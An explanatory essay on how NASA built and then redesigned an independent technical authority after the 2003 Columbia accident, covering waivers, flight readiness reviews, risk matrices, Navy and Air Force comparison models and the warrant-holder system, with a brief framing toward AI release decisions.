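# NASA's independent technical authority after the Columbia accident, and its fit to AI release decisions

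## The Columbia accident and how NASA decides to launch

NASA's independent technical authority is meant to keep engineering judgment separate from the pressure to launch. Engineers and safety officials who do not work for a spacecraft program's manager can set the program's technical requirements, and the manager needs their agreement to depart from one. NASA created the arrangement after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, redesigned it within about two years, and still uses a version of it. An AI company deciding whether to release a new model has a similar problem, because the people responsible for meeting the schedule may also judge whether the model is safe enough.

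### The accident

The fullest account of the accident is *Report Volume I* (2003) by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (the Columbia board). The board's thirteen investigators and a staff of more than 120 produced it in nearly seven months.

The orbiter, which most people call the shuttle, was a winged craft about the size of a small airliner that normally carried seven people. At launch it rode on the side of the external tank, which held the liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen for the orbiter's three main engines. Two solid rocket boosters supplied most of the thrust. An inch of insulating foam covered the tank to keep the propellants from boiling and ice from forming on the outside. The orbiter's structure was thin aluminum, so it needed a thermal protection system of tiles, blankets and panels to survive the heat of re-entry. The panels on the nose and the front edges of the wings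 were made of layered graphite cloth and had to withstand air at up to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit.

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, on the shuttle program's 113th flight. 81.7 seconds after launch, a large piece of foam came off the external tank near where the tank joined the orbiter, and a fifth of a second later it hit the leading edge of the left wing. The crew did not notice. Staff on the ground found the strike the next day when they reviewed the launch film. The crew completed a 16-day science mission, and as far as anyone knew, the spacecraft was in good condition. During re-entry on February 1, superheated air entered through the hole the foam had made in the wing and melted the structure behind it. The orbiter broke up over Texas 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven crew members died.

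Foam had come off the tank on earlier flights, and during Columbia's last flight managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The Columbia board gave the organizational causes of the accident as much weight as the foam, and its recommendations included a technical authority independent of the shuttle program.

### Who does what at NASA

The Administrator runs NASA from headquarters in Washington, and most of the staff work at field centers around the country. The most important centers for the shuttle were Johnson Space Center in Houston, which housed mission control and the shuttle program office; Kennedy Space Center in Florida, which prepared and launched the vehicle; and Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the tank, the engines and the boosters.

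Programs span several centers and use their buildings, facilities and support to build and fly something. Marshall's shuttle projects office, for instance, was in Alabama but belonged to the program office in Houston. The program manager was responsible for the program's cost, schedule and performance, and in 2003 reported to a deputy associate administrator at headquarters. Contractors did much of the work. United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin with more than 10,000 employees, ran the shuttle day to day, and Lockheed Martin built the external tanks near New Orleans.

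NASA's senior engineering official is its chief engineer, who works at headquarters and does not run a program. Some lower-level engineers also hold the title. During Columbia's flight, Rodney Rocha, an engineer at Johnson, was the designated chief engineer for only the thermal protection system.

Safety and mission assurance is the organization that checks whether programs comply with safety requirements. NASA set up its headquarters office after the 1986 Challenger accident, in which a shuttle and its crew were lost during ascent. The office set safety policy, watched for unusual events and signed off on each flight, but it had little analytical capacity of its own. The program manager had overall responsibility for shuttle safety, with a safety staff of one. Programs bought safety services from the centers' safety organizations, so a program's budget affected how much scrutiny it received.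 The Columbia board wrote that programs sustained "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them." One division chief at Johnson represented the center, the program and headquarters safety at once, so he had to independently assess his own work.

### From requirement to launch

A launch decision starts years before the launch, with requirements for what each piece of hardware must do or withstand. For example, the ring that attached each booster to the external tank had to bear 1.4 times the greatest load engineers expected in flight.

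The program or a contractor wrote a hazard report when a condition could endanger the vehicle. Managers used these reports to evaluate risk and to justify flying. Before each mission, the centers and contractors checked that the reports were still current and technically correct. The reports varied in quality, and the Columbia board's investigators found many that rested on subjective judgments, including the argument that earlier flights had gone well.

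If hardware did not meet a requirement, the program could fix it or seek a waiver, which is formal permission to fly anyway. The shuttle routinely flew with waivers. NASA's list of critical items contained 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 belonged to the gravest class, where a failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. Of those, 3,233, or about three in four, had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

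NASA could also grant a waiver very late. At 12:10 a.m. on the day Columbia launched, managers first discussed a problem with the booster attachment ring. Recent tests had shown that the metal was weaker than the minimum, so in the worst case the ring might not meet the 1.4 requirement. NASA analyzed the conditions it expected and waived the requirement for this flight, and Columbia lifted off ten and a half hours after the discussion began. The ring did not cause the accident, but the episode shows that a requirement might be waived with little time for debate near launch unless someone had both the standing and the will to insist on it.

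NASA held a flight readiness review about two weeks before each launch, chaired by the associate administrator for space flight, a headquarters official. The organizations involved presented their work, senior officials said whether they were "go" or "no go," and managers signed a certificate of flight readiness. By signing, the managers confirmed that the preparatory work was complete and accepted the remaining risk. A certificate could include exceptions. Columbia's, from the January 9 review, had one for tests on a cracked support assembly that would not finish until the day before launch.

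Safety officials took part at each stage. *Coordinating OSMA Participation in the Space Shuttle CoFR Process* (Kowaleski, 2006) describes the headquarters safety office's procedure three years after the accident. Safety staff first held their own readiness review. The chief of safety then sat on the flight readiness review board, and on launch day a headquarters safety representative followed the countdown from a back-up control room and could intervene at the final call for "go." Participants raised objections in these meetings. For example, NASA's *Getting to Yes* (2013) describes a shuttle review on February 3, sixteen days before a planned launch, at which the engineering and safety organizations had unresolved concerns about a broken part in a fuel-system valve.

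In the last two days before launch, the mission management team took over the decision. Its members were managers from engineering, systems integration, safety and flight operations, and its chair reported to the program manager. The team settled whatever the readiness review had left open and decided whether the countdown should continue. Nine minutes before Columbia's launch, every member reported "go," and the acting manager of launch integration, who belonged to the program, gave the final approval. The program therefore presided over the launch, although a headquarters official had presided over the certificate.

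The same team, under a different chair, remained responsible for serious problems during the flight. Deciding how and when to bring a crew home can be as dangerous as deciding to launch. Program rules required the team to meet every day, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* lists only five meetings during Columbia's sixteen-day flight. The first recorded discussion of the foam strike was on January 21, four days after engineers had spotted it, and followed items on a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Linda Ham, who chaired the team, told the meeting that "there is not much we can do about it."

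NASA follows much the same sequence today. On March 12, 2026, it held the flight readiness review for Artemis II, a mission to send four astronauts around the Moon. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) reported the result as "go," subject to finishing the remaining open work. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Review Certification Signing* (2026) shows Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, and Lori Glaze, the acting head of its exploration directorate, just after they signed the certificate. The crew took part remotely from Houston. According to KWBU's *Artemis II leaders unanimously vote to move forward with mission in April* (2026), Kshatriya asked whether anyone disagreed and paused for people to come forward, but nobody did. The mission management team met again shortly before the April 1 launch date, and Kshatriya then declared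 the mission "go," according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* (2026).

Asking for dissent and then waiting is better practice than taking silence for agreement, but Columbia's final poll was also unanimous. A unanimous "go" is weak evidence of safety unless the people in the room know about the problem and can raise it without serious consequences for themselves.

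### Likelihood, severity and the risk that remains

Officials at these reviews need a way to compare different risks, such as a cracked bracket and a valve that might fail. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), which is now in force, breaks a risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. A risk matrix plots likelihood against severity on a grid, and a hazard's square on that grid determines how managers treat it.

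The shuttle program's matrix defined severity and likelihood in words, and *NASA balancing the risk matrix* (Bergin, 2006) reproduced the definitions. A "catastrophic" hazard could kill someone or destroy a major part of the vehicle, a "critical" one could cause serious injury or force the crew to abort the mission, and a "marginal" one meant first aid or minor damage. Likelihood ran from "probable" (expected to happen in the life of the program) through "infrequent" (could happen, with significant limits or uncertainties in the controls) and "remote" (could happen, but not expected) to "improbable." A catastrophic hazard was acceptable for flight if it was rated "infrequent" but not if it was rated "probable." The decision to fly could therefore depend on whether engineers thought that an accident could happen or that they should expect it.

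Other parts of NASA attach numbers to risks. The grid below covers risks to human safety and comes from *Risk Management Process Requirements* (2018), a procedure used by NASA Ames, a research center in California.

| Likelihood | Injury, no lost time | Injury, lost time | Long-term harm | Disabling harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
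| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 1 in a million or less | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

In an invented example, a valve in a crew capsule might stick during the return to Earth, which would kill the crew. Engineers put the chance at 1 in 500, which makes the risk high. The program adds a backup valve, the estimate drops to 1 in 5,000, and the risk becomes medium. More work will never make it low, because even a one-in-a-million chance of death is medium on this grid. The grid's designers did this deliberately. They began by multiplying likelihood by consequence, then raised three squares from low to medium because NASA gives rare disasters more weight than multiplication alone would.

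The example also shows that people are likely to argue over the likelihood rating, and whoever has the right to choose it has a good part of the power to decide the launch. Suppose that before the backup valve went in, one engineer had estimated the chance at 1 in 900 and another at 1 in 1,100. Their estimates would be nearly the same, but one would have rated the likelihood high and the other medium. With a new vehicle, the data may not support either figure. John Honeycutt, who chaired the Artemis II mission management team, told reporters that NASA was being careful not to put probabilities on the mission because it had so little data, KWBU reported. He said that new rockets have historically succeeded only about half the time, but that he thought Artemis II was in a much better position than that.

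Residual risk is the risk that remains after the backup valve and every other planned fix. Someone has to accept it before the flight. At Ames, a project's own risk board, chaired by the project manager, could accept a medium risk by waiver, but a high risk needed approval from a management council. The agency-wide rules of 2022 are stricter about who is accountable. One named person, never a committee, must accept a risk to safety, and part of the justification must be that NASA has done everything practical to reduce it. A waiver that affects safety counts as accepting a risk, however it is labeled, and canceling a test that the program had promised to run can count as well.

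That named person is usually a manager in the program and cannot act alone. Holders of technical authority must agree that the technical case is sound, that the manager has the power to make this decision, and that the risk is acceptable. If a flight puts people in danger, the official representatives of the astronauts and their chain of command must also consent on their behalf. The Administrator consents for the general public.

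If a holder of technical authority refuses to agree, the decision goes to the next level of management under NASA's rules. A disagreement that persists can reach the Administrator, who is responsible for NASA's budget and schedule as well as its safety. An engineer's refusal might therefore stop a launch, or it might only require the Administrator to make the decision personally. Which of these happens depends on who may refuse, who pays that person, and who can overrule them.

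## What the investigators meant by independence

In 2003 the shuttle's program manager was responsible for cost and schedule, and the program also controlled its own technical requirements and waivers. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Columbia board, criticized this arrangement before Congress on September 4, 2003. According to the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), he said the manager had so much authority that "he could trade schedule against safety upgrades," and costs against research.

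NASA's leaders wanted to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, which depended on shuttle flights. Kenneth Hess, an Air Force general on the Columbia board, told the committee that managers' charts in December 2002 projected a delay of up to 45 days, but NASA kept the date. Gehman said that senior managers all denied there was any schedule pressure, while the people working on the shuttle all said it was enormous. He did not claim that the schedule had caused the accident. The board objected that nobody outside the program could refuse when the program gave up some safety to save time.

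The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an "independent" technical authority. The word can mean that someone other than the program pays the people who check it, or that someone else gives them orders and decides their promotions. It can also mean that the checkers own the technical requirements, so the program needs their consent to depart from one, or that they have enough expertise, data and equipment to do their own analysis. The board found that the shuttle's safety organization fell short on all four, though it did not present them as a list.

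### Money, orders, requirements and expertise

The shuttle program paid both its engineers and its safety staff. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that, as a result, "they are not going to tell their boss that he is in trouble." He overstated the point, since engineers did ask for pictures of Columbia's wing. But the Columbia board found that the worried engineers mostly discussed their concerns with colleagues rather than taking them to the mission management team. The board also thought that cost and schedule could unintentionally influence safety discussions.

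One division chief at Johnson had to assess his own work, a problem that paying safety staff from another budget would not have solved. The Columbia board counted four roles for him. For example, he advised the program manager on safety and then organized the review used to inform headquarters whether the safety preparations were adequate. NASA's inspector general had complained about overlapping safety jobs in March 2001, nearly two years before the accident. Gehman also said that promotions all came from the shuttle program, so even an engineer with a secure salary had a reason not to annoy its managers.

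The waivers show the risk of letting a program control its own requirements. NASA granted 3,233 waivers for the shuttle's gravest hazards. It did so when it could not redesign or replace a part, and some parts, such as a wing, cannot have a backup, so the number of waivers alone does not prove carelessness. It is more worrying that over 1,160 of them had gone ten years without a review, and that the program that benefited from each waiver would also have had to reopen it. A committee that studied shuttle risk management after Challenger had warned in 1988 that waiver decisions were subjective, and that the written justifications leaned toward proving a design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it.

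Expertise is the hardest of the four to supply by reorganizing. In May 2003 Gehman told a Senate committee that "the Safety Organization sits right beside the person making the decision" but had nothing behind it, according to SpaceRef's *Transcript (Part 4)* (2003). The Columbia board wrote that this left safety officials to either approve the program's analysis without checking it or try to win an argument in a meeting where the other side almost always had more information.

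After the foam strike, for example, Boeing engineers in Houston estimated the damage with Crater, a computer model that predicted how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's tiles. The foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater could properly model. The Houston team had only recently taken over this work from more experienced colleagues in California, and did not ask them for help. The safety staff did not step in. A safety officer with a separate salary and boss would have made no difference without knowing enough about Crater to see that the engineers were using it far outside its limits.

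NASA had been losing that kind of knowledge for years as contractors took over more of the work. In written answers to the House Committee on Science, Gehman said mandatory government inspections of the shuttle had fallen from over 40,000 in the early 1990s to about 8,500 in 2003. The Columbia board could not connect this cut to the accident, but it was concerned that NASA had gone too far and had weakened its own engineers' ability to oversee contractors.

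### Earlier attempts, 1986 to 2002

Other investigators had recommended much of this before. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House science committee, said in *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA’s Organizational and Management Challenges* that the Columbia board had been able to follow "a well-worn path."

According to the Columbia board, the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident in 1986, recommended a safety office under an associate administrator who would report directly to the Administrator. The office was to have direct authority over safety throughout NASA, enough staff to use that authority, and no responsibility for running programs. Administrator James Fletcher created a headquarters safety office that July, and NASA abolished the position of chief engineer in the process. The new associate administrator reported to the Administrator as recommended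 but did not get direct authority, and safety staff still relied on programs and centers for money.

In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA had concentrated on making the headquarters safety office independent, while safety offices at the field centers still got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. Most NASA safety managers thought central funding would make them independent. The GAO's report, *Funding for NASA's Safety Organizations Should Be Centralized*, recommended that change, but NASA had still not made it by Columbia's final flight.

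NASA set up the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team in 1999 after several close calls. The team, led by Harry McDonald, concluded that the program was using past success to justify greater risk and that the desire to cut costs was weakening its risk management. It also thought the safety organization was not independent enough, and wanted it to oversee the program again instead of only auditing it. A congressman later asked Gehman why NASA had not heeded the team. Gehman answered that NASA had followed up on some recommendations and disagreed with others. He gave several reasons for its resistance to outside reviews, including tight budgets, schedule pressure and NASA's belief that "it knows better."

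The boldest proposal came from a 14-member task force in July 2002, six months before Columbia's launch. The task force, supported by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, was studying whether NASA should open more shuttle work to competition among contractors. It reported that NASA had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed that the certificate of flight readiness require "three keys," held by NASA, the contractor that operated the shuttle, and a new independent safety organization. Any of them could stop a launch by withholding its key.

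The Columbia board agreed that an independent safety function should be able to stop preparations for a flight, or intervene after launch if something went wrong, though it did not think the three keys were a perfect solution.

NASA never tried full independence, so this history does not show that it would have worked, but it does show why the Columbia board wanted more than another safety office or set of procedures. The board considered recommending only better management practices but decided that they had "critical limitations." It also considered grounding the shuttle. It decided that the best chance was to change who controlled the shuttle's technology, and looked for organizations that already divided control this way.

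### Two Navy programs and a launch verifier

Naval Reactors, the first of its models, is a joint organization of the Navy and the Department of Energy, responsible for the nuclear propulsion plants on Navy ships from research and design to disposal. The fleet operates the ships day to day, but only within limits that Naval Reactors sets. Naval Reactors' director serves for at least eight years, and the organization records the reasoning behind every technical requirement. By 2003 the nuclear Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

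At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate group of overseers. These engineers are independent of the fleet's need to have a ship in a certain place on a certain date. By contrast, the safety office that NASA created in 1986 could watch the engineering but did not control it. Naval Reactors' structure may not fully explain its safety record. In *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, Bowman (2003), then the program's director, emphasized a culture of responsibility and accountability when he explained its safety to Congress.

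SUBSAFE is the Navy's program for keeping submarines from flooding and helping them recover if they do. The Navy started it in 1963, two months after losing the submarine Thresher, and limited how deep each submarine could go until it passed a new certification. A program manager who wants to adapt a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from two other organizations. One has final authority over the technical requirements, and the other verifies that submarines comply with them. Rear Admiral Sullivan told Congress that his engineering office held the final technical authority (Sullivan, 2003). The Navy grants few waivers, and the Columbia board found the program relatively immune to budget pressure.

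After the September hearing, Representative Ralph Hall questioned in writing whether either Navy program was a good guide for NASA. Submarines are in regular operation, he pointed out, while the Columbia board itself insisted that the shuttle was still a developmental vehicle. According to the House Committee on Science, Gehman replied that no comparison would be perfect, and that the Navy also had to research, design, build and test a complex system. That is a fair answer about the type of work, but it does not address the difference in experience. People who own a requirement can defend it better when they have thousands of reactor-years of evidence about which margins matter. The shuttle had spent about three years in orbit in total, so its engineers would often have to defend a requirement without knowing how much margin it contained.

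The third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center with about 2,200 technical staff that supports the Air Force's space launches. Its staff review a launch from the first design requirements to the countdown, using their own laboratories and analysis. They then send the Air Force a letter stating that they have independently verified that the vehicle is ready. The Columbia board wrote that the corporation was free of any schedule or cost pressure. That seems too strong, since the corporation works for the Air Force, which has its own launch dates. The board also did not explain whether the Air Force could go ahead without the letter. Of the three models, this one separates the checkers from the program most clearly, but it may give them the least power to stop anything.

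Aerospace's verification process is the only arrangement for which the Columbia board gave figures comparing launches inside and outside it. Expendable rockets, which fly once, failed 2.9 percent of the time with Aerospace's involvement and 14.6 percent of the time in the commercial sector. The board attributed the difference to the verification process, which it credited with reducing engineering errors.

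The numbers do not support so strong a conclusion. They come from a September 2002 briefing by the Aerospace Corporation itself, and the Columbia board did not report the years covered or the number of launches. For example, one failure in 34 Air Force launches and six in 41 commercial launches would give these percentages. With those counts, if the two groups were equally reliable, luck alone would produce a gap at least this favorable to the Air Force about one time in eleven. Ten times as many launches with the same percentages would practically rule out luck.

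Even then, something other than verification might explain the fivefold gap. Commercial companies may have flown more new rockets, which fail more often than established ones. The Air Force may also have paid for more testing, chosen more reliable vehicles, or delayed launches longer to fix problems because its satellites were so valuable. A better test would compare the same type of rocket over the same years with and without verification, or count the serious faults that Aerospace's staff caught after everyone else had missed them. The gap is consistent with a benefit from independent verification, but NASA cannot use it to estimate how large the benefit is.

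### What the Columbia board recommended

In Recommendation R7.5-1, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent "Technical Engineering Authority" for the shuttle and listed eight powers it should have at a minimum. The table lists each power beside the problem or need the board had identified.

| Power | What the Columbia board had found |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards for every shuttle project | The program controlled its own requirements |
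| Be the only body that can grant waivers from those standards | Managers waived a strength requirement on the day Columbia launched |
| Analyze trends and risks at every level, from subsystems to the whole enterprise | The problem database left out many foam strikes, which hid the trend |
| Own the hazard reports and the analyses of how parts might fail | The program never challenged a weak hazard report on debris |
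| Analyze hazards across the whole vehicle | Since 2001 the program had required Boeing to analyze only subsystems |
| Decide what counts as an anomaly | Managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter |
| Independently verify readiness for launch | The program controlled the engineering and safety work behind the readiness review |
| Approve the plan for recertifying the shuttle | The shuttle would need recertification to fly beyond 2010 |

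NASA headquarters was to fund the authority directly, and the authority was to have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. The recommendation therefore covered all four kinds of independence. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the authority would need more government employees, with their own career paths, and that its engineers would earn rewards for raising problems.

R7.5-2 would give the headquarters office for safety and mission assurance its own resources and direct authority over everyone in the shuttle program's safety organization. This was close to what the Rogers Commission had wanted 17 years earlier. Under the two recommendations, the technical authority would decide what the shuttle had to withstand, and the separate safety organization would check whether the program had complied.

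Moving so much work out of the program could lead its engineers to stop treating safety as their own responsibility. They also need to set standards, watch trends and look for hazards while they design and maintain the vehicle, and if another organization owns all of that, they may start passing every difficult question to it. The arrangement works better if the program does the analysis first and the authority has the people and data to repeat it. Doing the analysis twice is slower and more expensive, and a future budget office could easily mistake the second analysis for waste.

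NASA had to prepare a detailed plan for these changes before flying again, but it did not have to complete them. It then had to report to Congress every year on its progress. Sheila Widnall, a former Secretary of the Air Force who served on the Columbia board, told the committee that the new organizations had specific attributes and that "you could almost check them off." The attributes did not include a rule for settling disagreements between the authority and NASA's leaders.

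### Whether the authority could stop a launch

The Columbia board did not specify what would happen if the authority used its power to "independently verify launch readiness" and found that a shuttle was not ready. That power could be a binding veto, which nobody in the organization can overrule, or an appealable objection, which stops an action only until a higher official decides.

The power over waivers is clearer. The program would need a waiver to fly with a part that did not meet a requirement, and only the technical authority could grant one. Under that rule, managers on the morning of Columbia's launch would have had to persuade engineers with no stake in the launch date that the booster's attachment ring was strong enough. The same power could have applied to the foam. Hall's written questions to Gehman gave the impact that the shuttle's tiles and wing panels had to withstand as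 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped one foot. Gehman answered that the panels were much tougher than that, but nobody knew how much tougher. An authority that controlled the requirement could have refused to waive it until NASA found out. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the Columbia board could see no way to catch a problem like the foam except to have people with no interest in cost or schedule review departures from requirements.

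A vehicle can meet every written requirement and still worry an engineer. The authority then has no waiver to refuse, so its power to stop the launch would depend on what "verify" means. When the Columbia board discussed the three keys, it supported a power to shut down flight preparations, which suggests that it wanted more than an advisory letter. But it did not put that power into R7.5-1. It also wrote that technical and safety engineers should have a voice "equal to" the program manager's, so someone above both would usually have to settle a disagreement.

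Three board members also explained how to take a decision away from the shuttle program, but none of them proposed taking it away from the NASA Administrator. When Representative Ken Calvert asked how independent the new body would be, Gehman testified that it would be independent of the program but still part of NASA. He said that the Columbia board had described what the organization should do and had deliberately left out "the wiring diagram." Widnall said that NASA would have to decide where to put the authority and whom it would report to. Stephen Turcotte, another member, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

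R7.5-1 would thus have given the authority a veto over the program manager, but not a binding veto within NASA, because the Administrator would still be in charge of both and could try to overrule a refusal, change the requirement or replace the person who refused. NASA had to work out how far up a program manager could appeal and who would hold the authority, which it first gave to named engineers called warrant holders.

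The recommendation also gave the technical authority less power once a shuttle was in orbit, because most of the eight powers applied before launch. Managers turned down the requests for pictures of Columbia's wing during the flight. The authority could have declared the foam strike an anomaly, which would have made the strike harder to dismiss, but R7.5-1 did not expressly allow it to order the pictures.

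## Authority given to named engineers, and its redesign

NASA answered the Columbia board's recommendation by giving technical authority to individual engineers rather than to a new department. Administrator Sean O'Keefe delegated it to the chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists called warrant holders. Rex Geveden, a physicist who had been deputy director of Marshall Space Flight Center, became chief engineer in November 2004. Earlier chief engineers had mostly advised the Administrator, sometimes without much influence. According to Government Executive's spring 2005 article *Risky Business*, Geveden was the first NASA executive to own the agency's technical requirements, and only he and the engineers he authorized could waive them.

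### Warrant holders

Each warrant belonged to a named person rather than a post. The chief engineer chose someone with proven expertise and mature judgment, and that person answered for every decision within the warrant's scope. Two directives governed the system, NPD 1240.4 for policy and NPR 1240.1 for procedures. Both are dated July 2005, although Geveden had issued the first warrants by January. Under NPD 1240.4, a warrant holder could not report to a program manager or depend on a program for funding.

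System warrants covered a vehicle or a large part of one. The shuttle had three, one each for the orbiter, the propulsion systems and ground operations. The space station had its own. Discipline warrants covered a field of engineering wherever NASA practiced it, such as thermal analysis or nondestructive testing, which looks for flaws in a part without damaging it. The orbiter's warrant holder could, for example, ask the thermal protection warrant holder about a problem with the tiles.

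Warrant holders set and maintained the technical standards in their area and approved any departure from them. They compared technical alternatives and stated their position on the requirements at the flight readiness review. NPR 1240.1 required them to make sure that someone analyzed the hazards and the ways a part might fail, and that the results shaped the requirements. The Columbia board had wanted the technical authority to own the hazard reports, but NPR 1240.1 still allowed the program to write them.

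Warrant holders could not do all this work alone, so each one recruited "trusted agents," engineers around the agency who gathered and analyzed data. Most of the technical authority's staff therefore already worked elsewhere at NASA, often on the projects they were helping to check.

Warrant holders and their agents charged their time on warrant work to a service pool at headquarters. The chief engineer set the pool's budget and a council of senior managers approved it, so a program manager could not punish a warrant holder by cutting this money. But the mission directorates, the headquarters divisions that ran NASA's programs, had to supply the pool's resources. This made the pool less independent, because officials above the shuttle program might still cut its budget.

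A warrant holder's authority equaled a program manager's only on questions of human safety. The manager still balanced cost against schedule. If the two disagreed about whether something was safe, they could take the dispute to headquarters.

### One waiver under the warrant system

Under the warrant system, managers could not have waived the strength requirement for Columbia's booster attachment ring themselves. They would have had to send the request to someone else, probably the holder of the propulsion warrant.

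The warrant holder could then have asked specialists in structures and materials whether the metal tests and the load estimate were sound. Trusted agents might have repeated the calculation and charged their hours to the service pool. After considering alternatives, such as replacing the ring or launching only in weather that kept the loads low, the warrant holder would have approved or refused the waiver. The warrant holder did not need Geveden's consent to approve it.

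If the warrant holder refused, the program could fix the ring or appeal to headquarters. If the warrant holder approved, the chief engineer still had to sign the certificate of flight readiness. Government Executive reported that Geveden could stop a shuttle launch by withholding his signature.

As chief engineer, Geveden could refuse to sign off on a launch, but his refusal could be appealed and overruled. He held his authority by delegation from the Administrator, who could take it back, and NASA's rules sent safety disputes up to headquarters. Overruling him would still have been unusually risky after Columbia, because an Administrator who launched without the chief engineer's signature would have had to explain that decision to Congress if anything went wrong.

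Under the warrant system, a waiver request could still arrive at midnight, and a warrant holder with ten hours to decide might feel nearly as much pressure as a manager would. But the warrant holder would at least have had to approve the waiver in their own name.

### The months before the return to flight

By late January 2005, Geveden had issued 25 warrants to 18 people, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report for 2005* (2005). NASA had identified about 70 areas that needed a warrant holder and expected the number to reach as many as 150. By spring, 44 people held warrants, including 29 shuttle experts.

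On April 7, NASA moved the shuttle Discovery to its launchpad for the first flight since the accident. About 300 requests for waivers or other departures from requirements still needed a decision from Geveden or one of his shuttle experts. The launch was then planned for May 15, so they would have had to settle about eight a day, weekends included, to finish on time. Government Executive reported private grumbling about how long this was taking.

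Wayne Hale, who chaired the mission management team, was more positive in public. He told the magazine that the warrant holders were "giving us a serious independent engineering evaluation" and that he thought this would help keep program management on track. Hale belonged to the side that the warrant holders were supposed to check, so his approval is some evidence in the system's favor. But he spoke before any shuttle had launched under the system, and at a time when NASA's leaders officially supported it.

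The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which has advised NASA since 1968, had made technical authority its highest priority. In January it was very pleased with NASA's progress, but it asked how warrant holders could stay autonomous while remaining in their original organizations. It also wanted NASA to define how trusted agents would work and how warrant holders should divide their time. The panel had some ties to the project it was judging. O'Keefe had appointed all its members, and Walt Cantrell, a retired admiral who had recently served on it, was helping NASA set up the system.

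Steven Wallace, who had served on the Columbia board before joining the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said in April that NASA had "got off to a shaky start" with technical authority but that this no longer worried the panel, according to its *Second Quarterly Report for 2005* (2005). He noted that NASA had gone further than the board asked by extending the system beyond the shuttle and making it a condition for flying again. He was also encouraged that technical authority had become a sort of "hot line" for problems that people could not resolve through the normal chain of command. The panel did not name those problems, so it is hard to judge how serious they were. Still, the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had lacked such an outlet. An outside task group on the return to flight also accepted NASA's plan.

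The chief engineer's office helped to fund work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that described four ways the new authority could fail (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005, *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*). The authority could approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had no effect on the hardware. The researchers then built a computer model of the shuttle program in which workload, staffing, launch pressure and risk all affected one another.

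They ran the model 200 times, varying the assumptions about the technical authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others, its effectiveness rose quickly and then collapsed. Problems arrived faster than warrant holders and trusted agents could investigate them, so people cut corners, the fixes got worse, and more problems followed. By the end, staff were issuing large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

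The three-in-four success rate depends on the relationships and range of assumptions the researchers chose for the model, so it is not an estimate of the real system's chance of success. The model is more useful for showing how the authority might break down, and the backlog of 300 requests suggests that overload was a realistic concern. Dulac and colleagues concluded that NASA might need to spread technical decisions among more people.

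They also found a gap in the system's independence. Warrant holders had separate budgets and managers that shielded them from a program's cost and schedule pressure, but they could base their decisions on analyses by trusted agents, who were not independent because they still had project work to finish.

Discovery flew in July 2005 and returned safely, but cameras showed that the external tank had shed foam again. Warrant holders could make a program justify its departures from the requirements, but this authority could not make up for engineers' incomplete understanding of why foam came off.

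### The redesign

Michael Griffin, an engineer with long experience in the space industry, became NASA Administrator in April 2005. In July he promoted Geveden to associate administrator, in charge of NASA's daily operations. He also had the directors of the ten centers report to Geveden instead of to the mission directorates. That fall, Government Executive's *The New Regime* reported that Griffin had warned of a change to the technical authority's structure. In late September he made Christopher Scolese chief engineer, according to SpaceDaily's *NASA Names Scolese New Chief Engineer* (2005).

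On November 3, 2005, Griffin told the House science committee that he had already reorganized NASA's engineering and program structure to get independent technical excellence, and that the changes needed time to take effect (SpaceRef, *Hearing on Status of NASA's Programs*, 2005). Warrant holders were still working in early 2006, and in the middle of that year the old and new systems existed side by side while each center planned its own transition. NASA then wrote the new arrangement into its general rules for managing programs.

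The redesign abolished both kinds of warrant and moved technical authority into the centers' existing engineering organizations. There it followed the normal chain of command, with a chief engineer for each project.

| | Warrant system | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Path of delegation | Administrator, chief engineer, warrant holder | Usually through the center directors |
| Owner of a technical requirement | A named warrant holder | The engineering organization responsible for that discipline |
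| Where a program sends a waiver request | The warrant holder for its system | The technical authority designated for that program |
| Agency-wide specialists | Discipline warrant holders, who could approve or refuse | Technical fellows, who advise |
| Pay for technical authority work | Service pool at headquarters | Still separate from program budgets |

The redesign still gave authority to named people. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, a later training presentation, describes technical authorities as individuals whom NASA selects at different levels to oversee programs independently. It lists separate authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. The centers' safety organizations could now waive safety requirements on their own and take disputes to their center director and NASA's chief of safety.

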